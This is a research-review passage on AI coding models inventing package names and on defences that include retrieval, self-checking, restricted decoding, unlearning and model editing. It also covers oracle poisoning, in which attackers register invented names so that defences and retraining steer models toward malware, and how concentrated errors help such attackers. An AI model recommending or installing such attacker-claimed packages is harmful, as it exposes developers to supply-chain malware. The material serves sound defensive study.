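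A developer can also install a package in a sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or private files. This protects the developer's computer from code that runs during installation and lets a security team watch what the package does. But malware that stays inactive until the finished program runs on a company's server will have access to whatever that program can reach.

#### Company firewalls and human review

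In October 2026, GitHub introduced a firewall that checks npm packages against a company's policy before anyone can install them (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). It looks at factors including malware warnings, install scripts, the package's age and attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built (The Hacker News, 2026, *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation*).

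Malware warnings can't stop a package that nobody has reported. Attestations help show that a release came from its usual source, but a slopsquatter can be the genuine publisher of a malicious package. Attestations are also uncommon in some registries. On PyPI, only 17% of uploads in 2025 had one, so a company that required them for Python packages would have to refuse most new files.

None of these automatic checks can determine whether a package is the one the user wanted. A person who knows the project often can, and the engineer at Softjourn was suspicious enough not to install the recommended package. A seven-day cooldown would probably have blocked that package, which was a few days old, but only until the week was over. Human review is slow, and people get careless when nearly every package they check is fine, so it makes sense to reserve it for packages the project has never used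 before, since that is when an invented name gets in. An AI agent that installs software by itself must therefore stop and ask before adding a new package, even if it has already searched for the right one.

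## Can models be stopped from inventing names?

Researchers have made models invent fewer package names by showing them relevant real packages, having them check their own answers, and training them further. Another method blocks names that aren't on a list of packages as the model writes. This can reduce the rate of invented names to zero, but the model may still choose the wrong package. Except where noted, the error rates below are shares of package mentions.

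### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on two downloadable models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

Retrieval means looking up relevant information and adding it to the user's question. The researchers took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and had Llama 2 write questions that each package could help answer. This produced 65,000 short statements, each linking a package to a topic. A program then added the five most similar statements to each programming question.

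For self-checking, the researchers asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it labeled a package invalid, they had it answer again without that package, up to five times.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. The researchers fine-tuned on 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after removing the invented names. The table shows the error rates in percent.

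| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Self-checking | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to call packages valid whether they existed or not. Fine-tuning worked best, but it cut DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek's drop contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the methods maintained code quality.

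Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, report a larger loss for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. They also found that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow instructions on how to format answers.

### Confirming packages before rewriting the code

Li and Gao developed a more careful form of self-checking, which they call Chain-of-Confirmation:

1. The model writes code, then lists the packages that the code installs and the registry for each.
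2. In a separate question for each package, the model says whether that exact name exists.
3. The model writes the code again, using only the packages it has confirmed.

A model may answer more accurately when asked about a fact separately than when the fact is part of a larger task. Li and Gao tested this idea with GPT-4o-mini on 20,721 programming questions. They also tried two simpler instructions, one telling the model not to recommend packages that can't be found and the other to avoid recommending packages at all.

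| Method | Real packages named | Invented packages named | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,779 | 146 | 7.6% |
| Don't recommend unavailable packages | 1,308 | 90 | 6.4% |
| Avoid recommending packages | 763 | 46 | 5.7% |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,512 | 57 | 3.6% |

(The rates here come from the counts. The paper gives the first one as 7.48%.)

Chain-of-Confirmation halved the error rate, but the answers contained 15% fewer real packages. The simpler instructions lost 26% and 57% of the real packages, and their error rates were higher. Chain-of-Confirmation is also slower, because an answer with one package needs three more requests to the model, plus one for each additional package.

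The model checks the names from memory, so it can approve a name it invented. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes that this kind of check is vulnerable to the same errors it is meant to catch. The 57 remaining names either passed the check or entered the code during the rewrite.

Li and Gao also propose putting a program, such as a browser plugin, between the model and the developer. It would look up the packages, web addresses and GitHub accounts in the generated code and warn the developer about any problems. This avoids relying on the model's memory, but the program would depend on the registry being trustworthy.

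### Restricting the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Restricted decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the next token is chosen.

PackMonitor applies this to package names. It follows the model's answer without interfering until it reaches a `pip install` command in a block of code. From there it allows only tokens that can still lead to one of the 706,618 names on its copy of PyPI's list, and the name can end only when it matches a complete entry. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the new probability of an allowed token *v* is

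*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens).

#### A worked example

Suppose the list contains only the names AB, AC and DE, where each letter stands for one token. The user needs DE. The model starts with A 70% of the time and with D 30% of the time. After A, it continues with X (60%), B (30%) or C (10%). After D, it always continues with E. Its most likely answer is therefore AX (0.7 × 0.6 = 42%), but no package has that name.

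The restriction allows A or D as the first token, because listed names start with each. If the model chooses A, X can't come next, because no listed name starts with AX. B's probability rises from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and C's rises from 10% to 25%. After AB, the name has to end.

| Name | No restriction | Restricted decoding | Retry until a listed name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX (invented) | 42% | 0% | 0% |
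| AB (real but wrong) | 21% | 52.5% | 36% |
| AC (real but wrong) | 7% | 17.5% | 12% |
| DE (right) | 30% | 30% | 52% |

The output is always a listed name because every allowed token can still lead to one. But the user is no more likely to get the right package than before. The restriction blocks X only after the model has chosen A, so all the probability of the invented name goes to real packages that the user doesn't need.

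In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Spracklen says models can "pin themselves in a corner" by starting a name that has no valid ending. Restricted decoding ensures that the name always has a valid ending, but it can't go back and change a poor beginning.

The last column shows what would happen if a program rejected AX and made the model start again. The right package would come up more often, because the model would get another chance after a bad first token. But it would need about 1.7 attempts on average (1 / 0.58).

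The result also depends on which package the user needs. If the user needed AB, restricted decoding would raise the chance of a right answer from 21% to 52.5%. The method therefore works best when an invented name starts the same way as the right one.

#### PackMonitor's results

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five downloadable models from 2023 and 2024, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, each model answered 1,000 programming questions. Without a defence, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they named did not exist. With PackMonitor, none of the models invented a package.

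This result follows from the design, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The researchers measured whether the names were valid, not whether the packages suited the tasks.

With PackMonitor, answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. PackMonitor prepares the list for fast lookups in advance, which takes about 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names and 21 seconds for three million. It can then load the result in a quarter of a second or less.

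All five models kept exactly the same HumanEval scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. HumanEval asks for short functions that rarely need an install command, so the restriction probably never applied.

PackMonitor's bigger limitation is its coverage. It handles `pip install` commands in chat answers, but its tests didn't cover agents or the files that list a project's packages. It also doesn't act on import statements, where most package names in generated code appear. A user may see an invented name there and try to install it.

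### Training a model to stop

Unlearning is further training that makes a model stop producing certain output. It usually starts with a fixed list of things to remove, but nobody has a complete list of the package names a model might invent. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, therefore search for invented names during the training, a method they call adaptive unlearning:

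1. The model answers programming questions and lists the packages its code needs.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. After several rounds of training on the same answers, the model produces new ones.
5. When a question no longer leads to invented names, or after five cycles, the model rewords it.

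The training tries to minimise a total loss,

*L* = 1.00 × *L*(real names) + 1.25 × *L*(invented names) + 1.00 × *L*(other text).

The first term falls as the model gives real names a higher probability, and the second falls as it gives invented names a lower one. The third keeps the surrounding code and punctuation stable. In an early version without the third term, the model became much worse at programming.

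The researchers tested two DeepSeek Coder models. The coding score in the table is an average over four sets of programming tasks.

| Model | Error rate before | Error rate after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98% | 68.57% |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.40% | 73.17% |

The smaller model lost none of its average coding ability, unlike the fine-tuned DeepSeek model in the 2024 study. Both main parts of the training mattered. Reinforcing only the real names lowered its error rate to 12.06%, and suppressing only the invented names lowered it to 12.42%. Rewording the questions also helped, up to a point. In a separate test, the error rate was lowest, at 3.9%, after six rewordings and rose to 6.3% after ten.

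The main weakness of the study is its test set. The researchers trained on only 20 questions, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 that ChatGPT had written by rewording those 20. The results show that the improvement holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks.

The paper describes the method as surgical, which is only partly justified. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, to measure how far the smaller model's probabilities had moved from the original. It was 0.08 for ordinary code and 1.42 for package recommendations. But it was 0.99 for general instructions, so the training also changed how the model responded to requests unrelated to packages.

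#### A smaller edit

Retraining a whole model takes a lot of computing power. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, developed a method called BOUND that needs less. It finds the parts of a model that most affect whether the model is more likely to produce an invented name than a real one. It then trains a small set of additional parameters in those parts and leaves the original ones unchanged. The additions take up about 731 kilobytes, roughly 1/20,000 of the size of a fully retrained copy.

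They tested BOUND on versions of DeepSeek Coder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The reduction in the error rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|
| Recommending packages, questions used for the edit | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, new questions | 65.4% |
| Advising what to install with pip | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 12.8% |

A model that has learned to leave invented names out of a list may therefore still use them in code. Adaptive unlearning may reduce errors in code by less than *LLM Ghostbusters* found, since the paper measured error rates by asking the models to list packages.

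### The August 2026 comparison

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that work without retraining, on the same eight small models and four programming languages they had used to measure error rates. The table gives the average error rate over all 32 combinations of model and language. The figures for nudging, contrastive decoding and active layer-contrastive decoding are averages of the paper's individual results.

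| Defence | How it works | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model chooses tokens partly at random | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | A program adds information about relevant packages | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | The model always chooses the most probable token | 25.6% |
| Self-checking | The model reviews and corrects its answer, up to five times | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Another model supplies a token when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
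| Contrastive decoding | The program favours tokens that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one does | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | The program applies the DoLa method only to selected tokens | 33.8% |
| DoLa | The program favours tokens that gain probability between a model's early and late layers | 38.0% |

Retrieval had the lowest error rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. It reduced the average error rate by 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average by 12.7 points. Djire and colleagues suspect that the collection of npm packages or the search settings caused the increase, so a developer would need to test retrieval separately for each registry.

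The averages don't show how widely the results varied between models. Nudging made both DeepSeek models much worse, but for the other six models its average was 17.1%, almost the same as retrieval's 17.3%. Self-checking was the best method for Llama 8B in all four languages, but it raised the error rates of some other models.

A defence can also lower the error rate by making a model recommend fewer packages, or real packages that are irrelevant to the task. To test for this, Djire and colleagues compared the recommendations with real packages that had similar descriptions. They concluded that greedy decoding gave the best balance between reducing errors and keeping recommendations useful.

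I would be somewhat cautious about that conclusion. In all four languages, the paper gives exactly the same error rates for Llama 8B and DeepSeek 6.7B with greedy decoding as with no defence. This would be a strange coincidence if the models were choosing tokens partly at random without the defence, so some of these figures may be wrong.

Some defences also damaged the code. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek 6.7B's Rust programs contained syntax errors. Self-checking kept the syntax correct, but when the models wrote whole programs, they named more packages, both real and invented. The researchers didn't test retrieval on whole programs.

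Retrieval and self-checking were the most reliable defences when the user's question already contained a made-up package name. The error rate across the 32 combinations averaged about 73% without a defence, 59% with retrieval and 60% with self-checking. The other five methods only change how a model chooses tokens. A false name in the question can still steer the answer because these methods add no information about whether the package exists.

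### When an attacker's package is on the list

Retrieval, restricted decoding, fine-tuning and unlearning all depend on a list of real packages, which researchers normally take from a registry. These methods therefore share the weakness of a simple registry lookup, which is that an attacker can register an invented name. "Now that package is on the master list," Spracklen told Communications of the ACM.

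In the earlier example, suppose an attacker registers malware under the name AX and somebody updates the list. The restriction no longer blocks X, so AX is once again the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 42%, even though the model still names only listed packages.

The effect on unlearning could be worse. The program would classify AX as a real name, and the training would make the model more likely to recommend it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source that labels each name as real or invented. Nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake. Somebody who later discovers the malware can remove AX from a list immediately, but correcting the model would take more training.

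Churilov notes that the conditions for oracle poisoning occur but are rare, since outsiders registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. An attacker would presumably register the names that models repeat most often, which are also the most likely to come up during training.

A model that checks names from memory doesn't have this weakness at first, because registering AX doesn't change the model's answer until its developer trains it on newer text.

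#### Audited and dated lists

*LLM Ghostbusters* proposes training models only on a saved copy of the registry that somebody has audited for malicious registrations. This would work if the audit were reliable, but PyPI has more than 850,000 names, too many to review by hand.

A dated list is easier to make. It includes only packages that existed before a chosen date, so registering an invented name after that date doesn't help an attacker. Churilov used the same kind of cutoff to decide which names counted as invented.

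An earlier cutoff date for the list excludes more attacks but also more legitimate packages. At PyPI's current rate of 700 to 800 new projects a day, a year-old list would lack more than 250,000 projects. With restricted decoding, the model couldn't recommend any of these and might give the user an unrelated older package instead.

A dated list also includes any malware that was already on the registry on the chosen date. Because a PyPI user can take over a name after its owner deletes the project, a name that was safe then may belong to somebody else now. The list would have to record the owner as well as the name.

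Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend updating PackMonitor's list regularly so it stays complete. Unless someone reviews the new entries, each update could also add packages from attackers.

#### Curated lists

A curated list contains only packages that somebody has approved or that meet a standard such as popularity. The 20,000 packages in the 2024 retrieval test formed such a list. A newly registered malicious package would not have been on it, although the model could still have named that package from memory.

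Spracklen and colleagues considered curated lists better than a plain registry lookup, but still blunt and in need of constant maintenance. A list of 20,000 packages would cover only about 2% of PyPI, so many specialised packages would be missing. In an interview, Spracklen suggested combining retrieval from a curated list with fine-tuning on packages known to be good.

Software could help build such a list. *Names Can Hurt* describes programs that learn to recognise suspicious packages from details such as the number of maintainers, the download rank and the name's similarity to those of known packages. These details are better evidence of whether a package is safe than its existence alone, but a legitimate new project may also have one maintainer and few downloads.

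### The missing tests on leading models

None of these studies tested a defence on a leading 2026 model. Li and Gao used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, and the other researchers used downloadable models. The *LLM Ghostbusters* team could not afford to retrain a leading model. Churilov tested leading models without any of these defences, and they invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned.

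The results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones. If adaptive unlearning cut a 4% error rate by 88%, as it did for the smaller DeepSeek model, about 0.5% would remain. But the mistakes a strong model still makes may be harder to remove. Self-checking might work better in strong models, since it depends on how well a model recognises its own errors.

Restricted decoding should be able to guarantee a listed name with any model, because the guarantee depends on the list rather than the model. But it has to change the model's probabilities at every step, so the company that runs a closed model such as Claude or GPT would normally have to build it in.

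For agents, searching the web first prevented most wrong GitHub addresses in tests with much larger models, but those tests didn't cover packages.

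## Are more consistent errors easier to exploit?

If two models make equally many mistakes, the one that repeats the same few is easier to exploit, because each name an attacker claims reaches more people. But making a model more consistent often changes its error rate too, so the attacker may end up better or worse off.

### Bias, variance and concentration

Statisticians divide error into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has bias, and one that shows a different weight every time has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this idea to language models by asking a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is then roughly the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, variance is the tendency to switch between answers, and

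error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

They mainly used a logarithmic measure of error, but squared differences gave similar results and are easier to work out by hand. Suppose a model gives the right name with probability *c* and each wrong name *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. Halving the squared differences makes the two parts add up to the error rate, 1 − *c*:

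bias² = ½ × [(1 − *c*)² + Σ *q*ᵢ²]

variance = ½ × [1 − *c*² − Σ *q*ᵢ²]

If a model always gets a question wrong, *c* = 0. When it gives the same wrong name every time, bias² is 1 and the variance is 0. When it picks at random from 50 wrong names, Σ *q*ᵢ² is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, so bias² is 0.51 and the variance is 0.49. The error rate is 100% in both cases.

For such a question, Σ *q*ᵢ² is also the chance that two answers match. An attacker who sees one wrong answer and claims that name catches every later user in the first case, but only 2% in the second.

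Concentration, meaning how far the wrong answers to all questions fall on a few names, is a more useful measure than variance. Variance describes repeated answers to one question, whereas an attacker can exploit wrong answers to any question that users ask. A model might answer each of 50 questions with a different wrong name, and repeat that name whenever the question is asked. It would have no variance, but an attacker would need 50 names to catch everyone. Another model might give the same wrong name half the time in answer to all 50 questions. Its answers would vary a lot, but an attacker could catch half of its users with that one name.

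### How many users one name catches

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, outsiders can claim every wrong name in them, and users install whatever the model suggests. The table shows how many users an attacker would compromise by claiming the most common wrong names.

| How the wrong answers fall | Wrong answers | Caught with 1 name | Caught with 10 names | Caught with 50 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
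| On 50 different names | 50 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 on one name, 10 on others | 50 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| All on one name | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first two rows have the same error rate, but one claimed name catches 40 times as many users in the second row as in the first. In the last row, the error rate is 60% lower, but one claimed name still catches 20 times as many users as in the first row.

A defender gains as much from blocking a name as an attacker does from claiming it. Blocking the most common name leaves 49 dangerous answers in the first row, 10 in the second and none in the third.

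The last column shows that how concentrated the errors are makes no difference if the attacker can claim every wrong name in advance. An attacker could afford to claim 50 names, but would have to know which ones, and claiming many names attracts attention.

In general, the share of all answers that an attacker catches is

error rate × share of the wrong answers that contain a claimed name.

If the error rate stays the same, concentrating the errors on fewer names always helps an attacker who can claim only a few. If the error rate also falls, whether the attacker gains depends on which changes more, the error rate or the concentration. After a 60% fall in the error rate, for example, the share of errors that land on the claimed names has to rise to 2.5 times its earlier level for the attacker to capture as many errors as before.

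That share can't exceed 100%, so the percentage of answers the attacker catches can never exceed the model's error rate. In the second row, the attacker catches 4% of all answers with one name. If the error rate drops below 4%, that attacker is worse off however consistent the remaining errors are. In the first row, the attacker catches only 0.1% with one name, and so could gain from more consistent errors even if the error rate fell a lot.

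### What happens when the temperature changes

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, because it shifts probability towards the answers that are already most likely. If *p* is an answer's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At *T* = 0.5, that means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model chooses between the right name, one common wrong name and 20 rare wrong names with a probability of 1% each. (Real names often consist of several tokens, which complicates the calculation.)

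| Model's preference | Temperature | Right name | Common wrong name | Rare wrong names together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Right name | 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.3% | 0.6% |
| Wrong name | 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong name | 0.5 | 26.3% | 73.1% | 0.6% |

When the right name is the model's most likely output, the lower temperature cuts the error rate from 50% to 26.9%. This barely affects an attacker who has claimed the common wrong name, because most of the improvement comes from wrong names too rare to be worth claiming. When the wrong name is the most likely output, the lower temperature raises the error rate only slightly but helps the attacker a great deal.

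In real tests, lower temperatures usually reduced errors. Spracklen and colleagues found that all four models they tested at different temperatures invented more packages as the temperature rose. For the OpenAI models, the error rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then climbed steeply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 at the maximum of 2. The downloadable models could go up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default, so ordinary users would gain little from a lower setting. The researchers didn't report how concentrated the invented names were at each temperature, so their results can't show whether a lower temperature would help or hinder an attacker.

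Djire and colleagues compared default settings with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding lowered the average error rate for Python packages from 24.7% to 19.3%, but it also gives everyone who asks a question in the same words the same answer. If an attacker claims the most common invented name for each question, and each answer contains at most one invented name, greedy decoding helps the attacker unless those names made up more than 78% of the errors under default settings (19.3 / 24.7). Answers would still vary somewhat because users word their questions differently.

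Unit 42 found a less regular pattern with web addresses. At a temperature of 0.1, 34.64% did not resolve, compared with 32.52% at 0.7 and 43.10% at 1.5. It concluded that a higher temperature makes the problem considerably bigger.

However, Unit 42 counted each different address once, so its percentages depend on how varied the errors are as well as how frequent they are. Suppose 90 of 100 answers give the same correct address and ten are wrong. If the ten wrong answers are identical, one of the two different addresses is wrong, or 50%. If they all differ, 10 of 11 are wrong, or 91%. The error rate is 10% in both cases. The jump at 1.5 may therefore come partly from more varied errors, which are less useful to an attacker.

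### The same error rate with different concentration

Some results from Spira and colleagues allow a comparison at a fixed error rate. For seven of their ten recent GitHub repositories, no model ever named the right owner, so every model's error rate was 100%. The table shows how often four of the models gave their most common answer for these repositories, calculated from the paper's per-repository results.

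| Model | Average share of the most common answer | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 9% and 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 13% and 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 18% and 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 47% and 100% |

An attacker who registered one account per repository could therefore trap up to four times as many GPT-5.2 users as Gemini users, even though both models were always wrong.

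GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally consistent, but an attacker could exploit far more of GPT-5.2's errors. For five of the seven repositories, GPT-5.2's most common answer named an account that anyone could have registered. Claude Opus 4.5 named Anthropic's own GitHub account for four repositories and a well-known existing project for another. In one case, each model repeated its own wrong answer 100 times out of 100, but an attacker could have exploited only GPT-5.2's.

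For the same reason, an attacker could not exploit all of the 26 pairings in which one address made up more than half of the answers. These pairings may include four in which the most common answer was correct, and others in which it named an existing account. In 12 pairings, one address made up at least 90% of the answers.

Results from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, suggest that errors can become rarer and more concentrated at the same time. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash was always wrong about the recent repositories. When the same model ran in Gemini CLI, which sometimes searched the web, 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong. But the share of addresses that followed one simple pattern rose from at most 38% to 61%. The two tests worded the request differently, so the agent may not have caused the whole change.

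### Do better models repeat their mistakes more?

In these GitHub tests, the two most consistent models also had the lowest error rates across all ten repositories. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and other research has found mixed results.

Hägele and colleagues studied whether advanced AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The larger models made fewer errors, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency (variance) stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models made less consistent errors on questions that they reasoned about for longer.

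Naming a package usually takes little reasoning, so it may be more like the easy questions. If so, larger models would invent fewer package names but repeat the same ones more often. But the study didn't test package names, and an obscure programming task could be more like a hard question.

A rough comparison of the two big package studies also suggests that errors became more concentrated as the error rate fell. Each invented name came up 2.1 times on average in the 2024 study and 2.8 times in Churilov's 2026 study. The 2024 study had nearly three times as many answers, and a larger collection should contain more repeats. However, the change may be due more to the studies' different models and methods than to two years of progress.

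#### Combining several answers

Developers can reduce random mistakes by having a model answer several times and combining the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original size, but the bias stayed the same.

Majority voting would remove scattered errors in package names and leave the repeated ones. Suppose a program asks a model 11 times and takes the majority answer. If the model gives the right package 60% of the time and one wrong package 40% of the time, the vote returns the wrong one only about 25% of the time. If those percentages are reversed, the vote returns the wrong package about 75% of the time instead of 60%. Voting therefore lowers the error rate on questions the model mostly gets right but raises it on the others, where an attacker who has registered the wrong name would reach more victims.

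### Monoculture

Security researchers worried about shared weaknesses long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk, because if most computers run the same software, one worm or virus can attack them all. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), they recommended a mix of Windows, Mac OS and Linux, and compared the situation to early 20th-century cotton farming, when new strains helped farmers fight the boll weevil.

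Microsoft later added some variety within its own product. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling makes copies differ internally, so an attack designed for one may fail on another, while users see no difference.

Raising a model's temperature also adds variety, but it isn't a comparable defence because it changes the answer the user receives. The model then produces an attacker's chosen name less often, but it usually makes more mistakes. Using models from several companies avoids this drawback, but it protects users only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

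#### How often models share mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict, at least in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accuracy and shared mistakes were linked, even after accounting for shared developers, shared architecture and similar size.

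*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models share errors on multiple-choice tests, because question writers make some wrong options deliberately tempting. Two students who had never met would also tend to pick the same wrong options. Tempting options can't explain why models invent the same package names, since nobody gives them a list to choose from.

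Forecasting studies also find strong correlations between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found error correlations from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture may be causes.

These correlations exaggerate how alike the models are. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

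*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses correlation to estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth. If *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For copies of the same model, the average correlation was 0.679, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to check a doubtful answer.

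#### Has training made models more alike?

Churilov suggests that AI companies' methods for the later stages of training have converged, making models more alike. This is one of three possible reasons why the five models' error rates are so close, and Churilov didn't test it.

Two models could also have similar error rates, say 4% each, without ever inventing the same name. If converging methods were the main reason for shared names, the two Claude models should share more invented names than they do, since their later training was presumably similar.

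#### Accuracy against diversity

A shared system can be more accurate for each user and still leave the whole group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms ranking applicants with the same algorithm can hire worse employees overall than if each had judged independently, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement.

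Later work suggests that the danger is often small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the harm in one model of a hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

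None of these hiring studies includes an attacker, which limits the comparison. A shared mistake in hiring does harm only when it affects a good applicant. A slopsquatter looks for the most widely shared invented package name and publishes malware under it, so the loss of diversity matters more than in hiring. Even so, improvements in accuracy leave fewer errors to exploit, and that may still outweigh the harm from errors being more similar.

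### Why defenders may prefer consistent errors

Defenders can find repeated errors the same way attackers do, and Unit 42's watch list of domains depends on this. A developer can also reproduce a consistent error and check that a correction worked. When errors are scattered, defenders can't list the names in advance and must rely on general checks during installation.

The danger of consistent errors depends largely on who acts first. If a registry blocks a commonly invented name before an attacker claims it, the model's consistency becomes harmless. If the attacker claims the name first, the model keeps sending users to the malware until someone finds and removes it. That single removal then protects everyone who would have received the name.

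Defenders also have to repeat the work, because each new popular project on GitHub can produce another set of predictable wrong addresses. The platform has to keep up with all of these addresses, because an attacker needs to claim only one of them first.

Consistent errors also get past checks that look for disagreement between a model's answers. If a model gives five different package names in five attempts, a program can warn the user that the model is guessing, but the same invented name given five times looks like a confident answer. Such a check would have missed the 43% of invented names that came back every time in the 2024 repeat test. Asking another company's model wouldn't catch a name that both models invent.

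### Has anyone tested the claim directly?

None of these studies compared how often attackers exploit consistent and scattered errors at the same error rate. Spracklen and colleagues wrote that a persistent invented name is "more valuable for malicious actors". This makes sense because a name that recurs gives an attacker who registers it more chances to have the package installed, but they measured only how often names recurred.

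Unit 42 ranked invented domains by persistence, giving priority to those that both models produced at every temperature. It didn't publish how often attackers registered the persistent domains compared with the others, so its examples of persistent domains that attackers later used can't show that persistence made registration more likely.

Churilov's registration study is the closest thing to a direct test. After about six months, outsiders had registered one of the 104 names that all five models invented (1.0%) and 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). If attackers were already seeking out the names that reach the most users, a larger share of the 104 should have been registered.

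This is weak evidence against the claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 percentage points lower to 4.2 points higher for the universal names, so their true registration rate could be almost five times that of the others. PyPI's rules also block some of the universal names. Judging by the earlier reviews by PyPI and Socket, outsiders could have registered only 20 to 53 of the 104, and one registration among those would be a rate of 2% to 5%. The comparison is even harder to make because the universal names were published by accident and the purpose of most registrations is unknown.

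A more direct experiment would be to publish harmless packages under repeated and one-off names and count the installations. Spracklen and colleagues decided against publishing even empty packages, because it would mislead users, waste resources and possibly break the registry's rules.

Researchers could test part of the claim without registering any invented names. They could choose two sets of questions with the same error rate, one with concentrated errors and one with scattered errors, and list the most common invented names from each. Then they could reword the questions, ask them again, and count how many new answers contained a listed name. That would measure how many users an attacker could reach. They would need a registry's records of failed lookups to learn whether people try to install those names.
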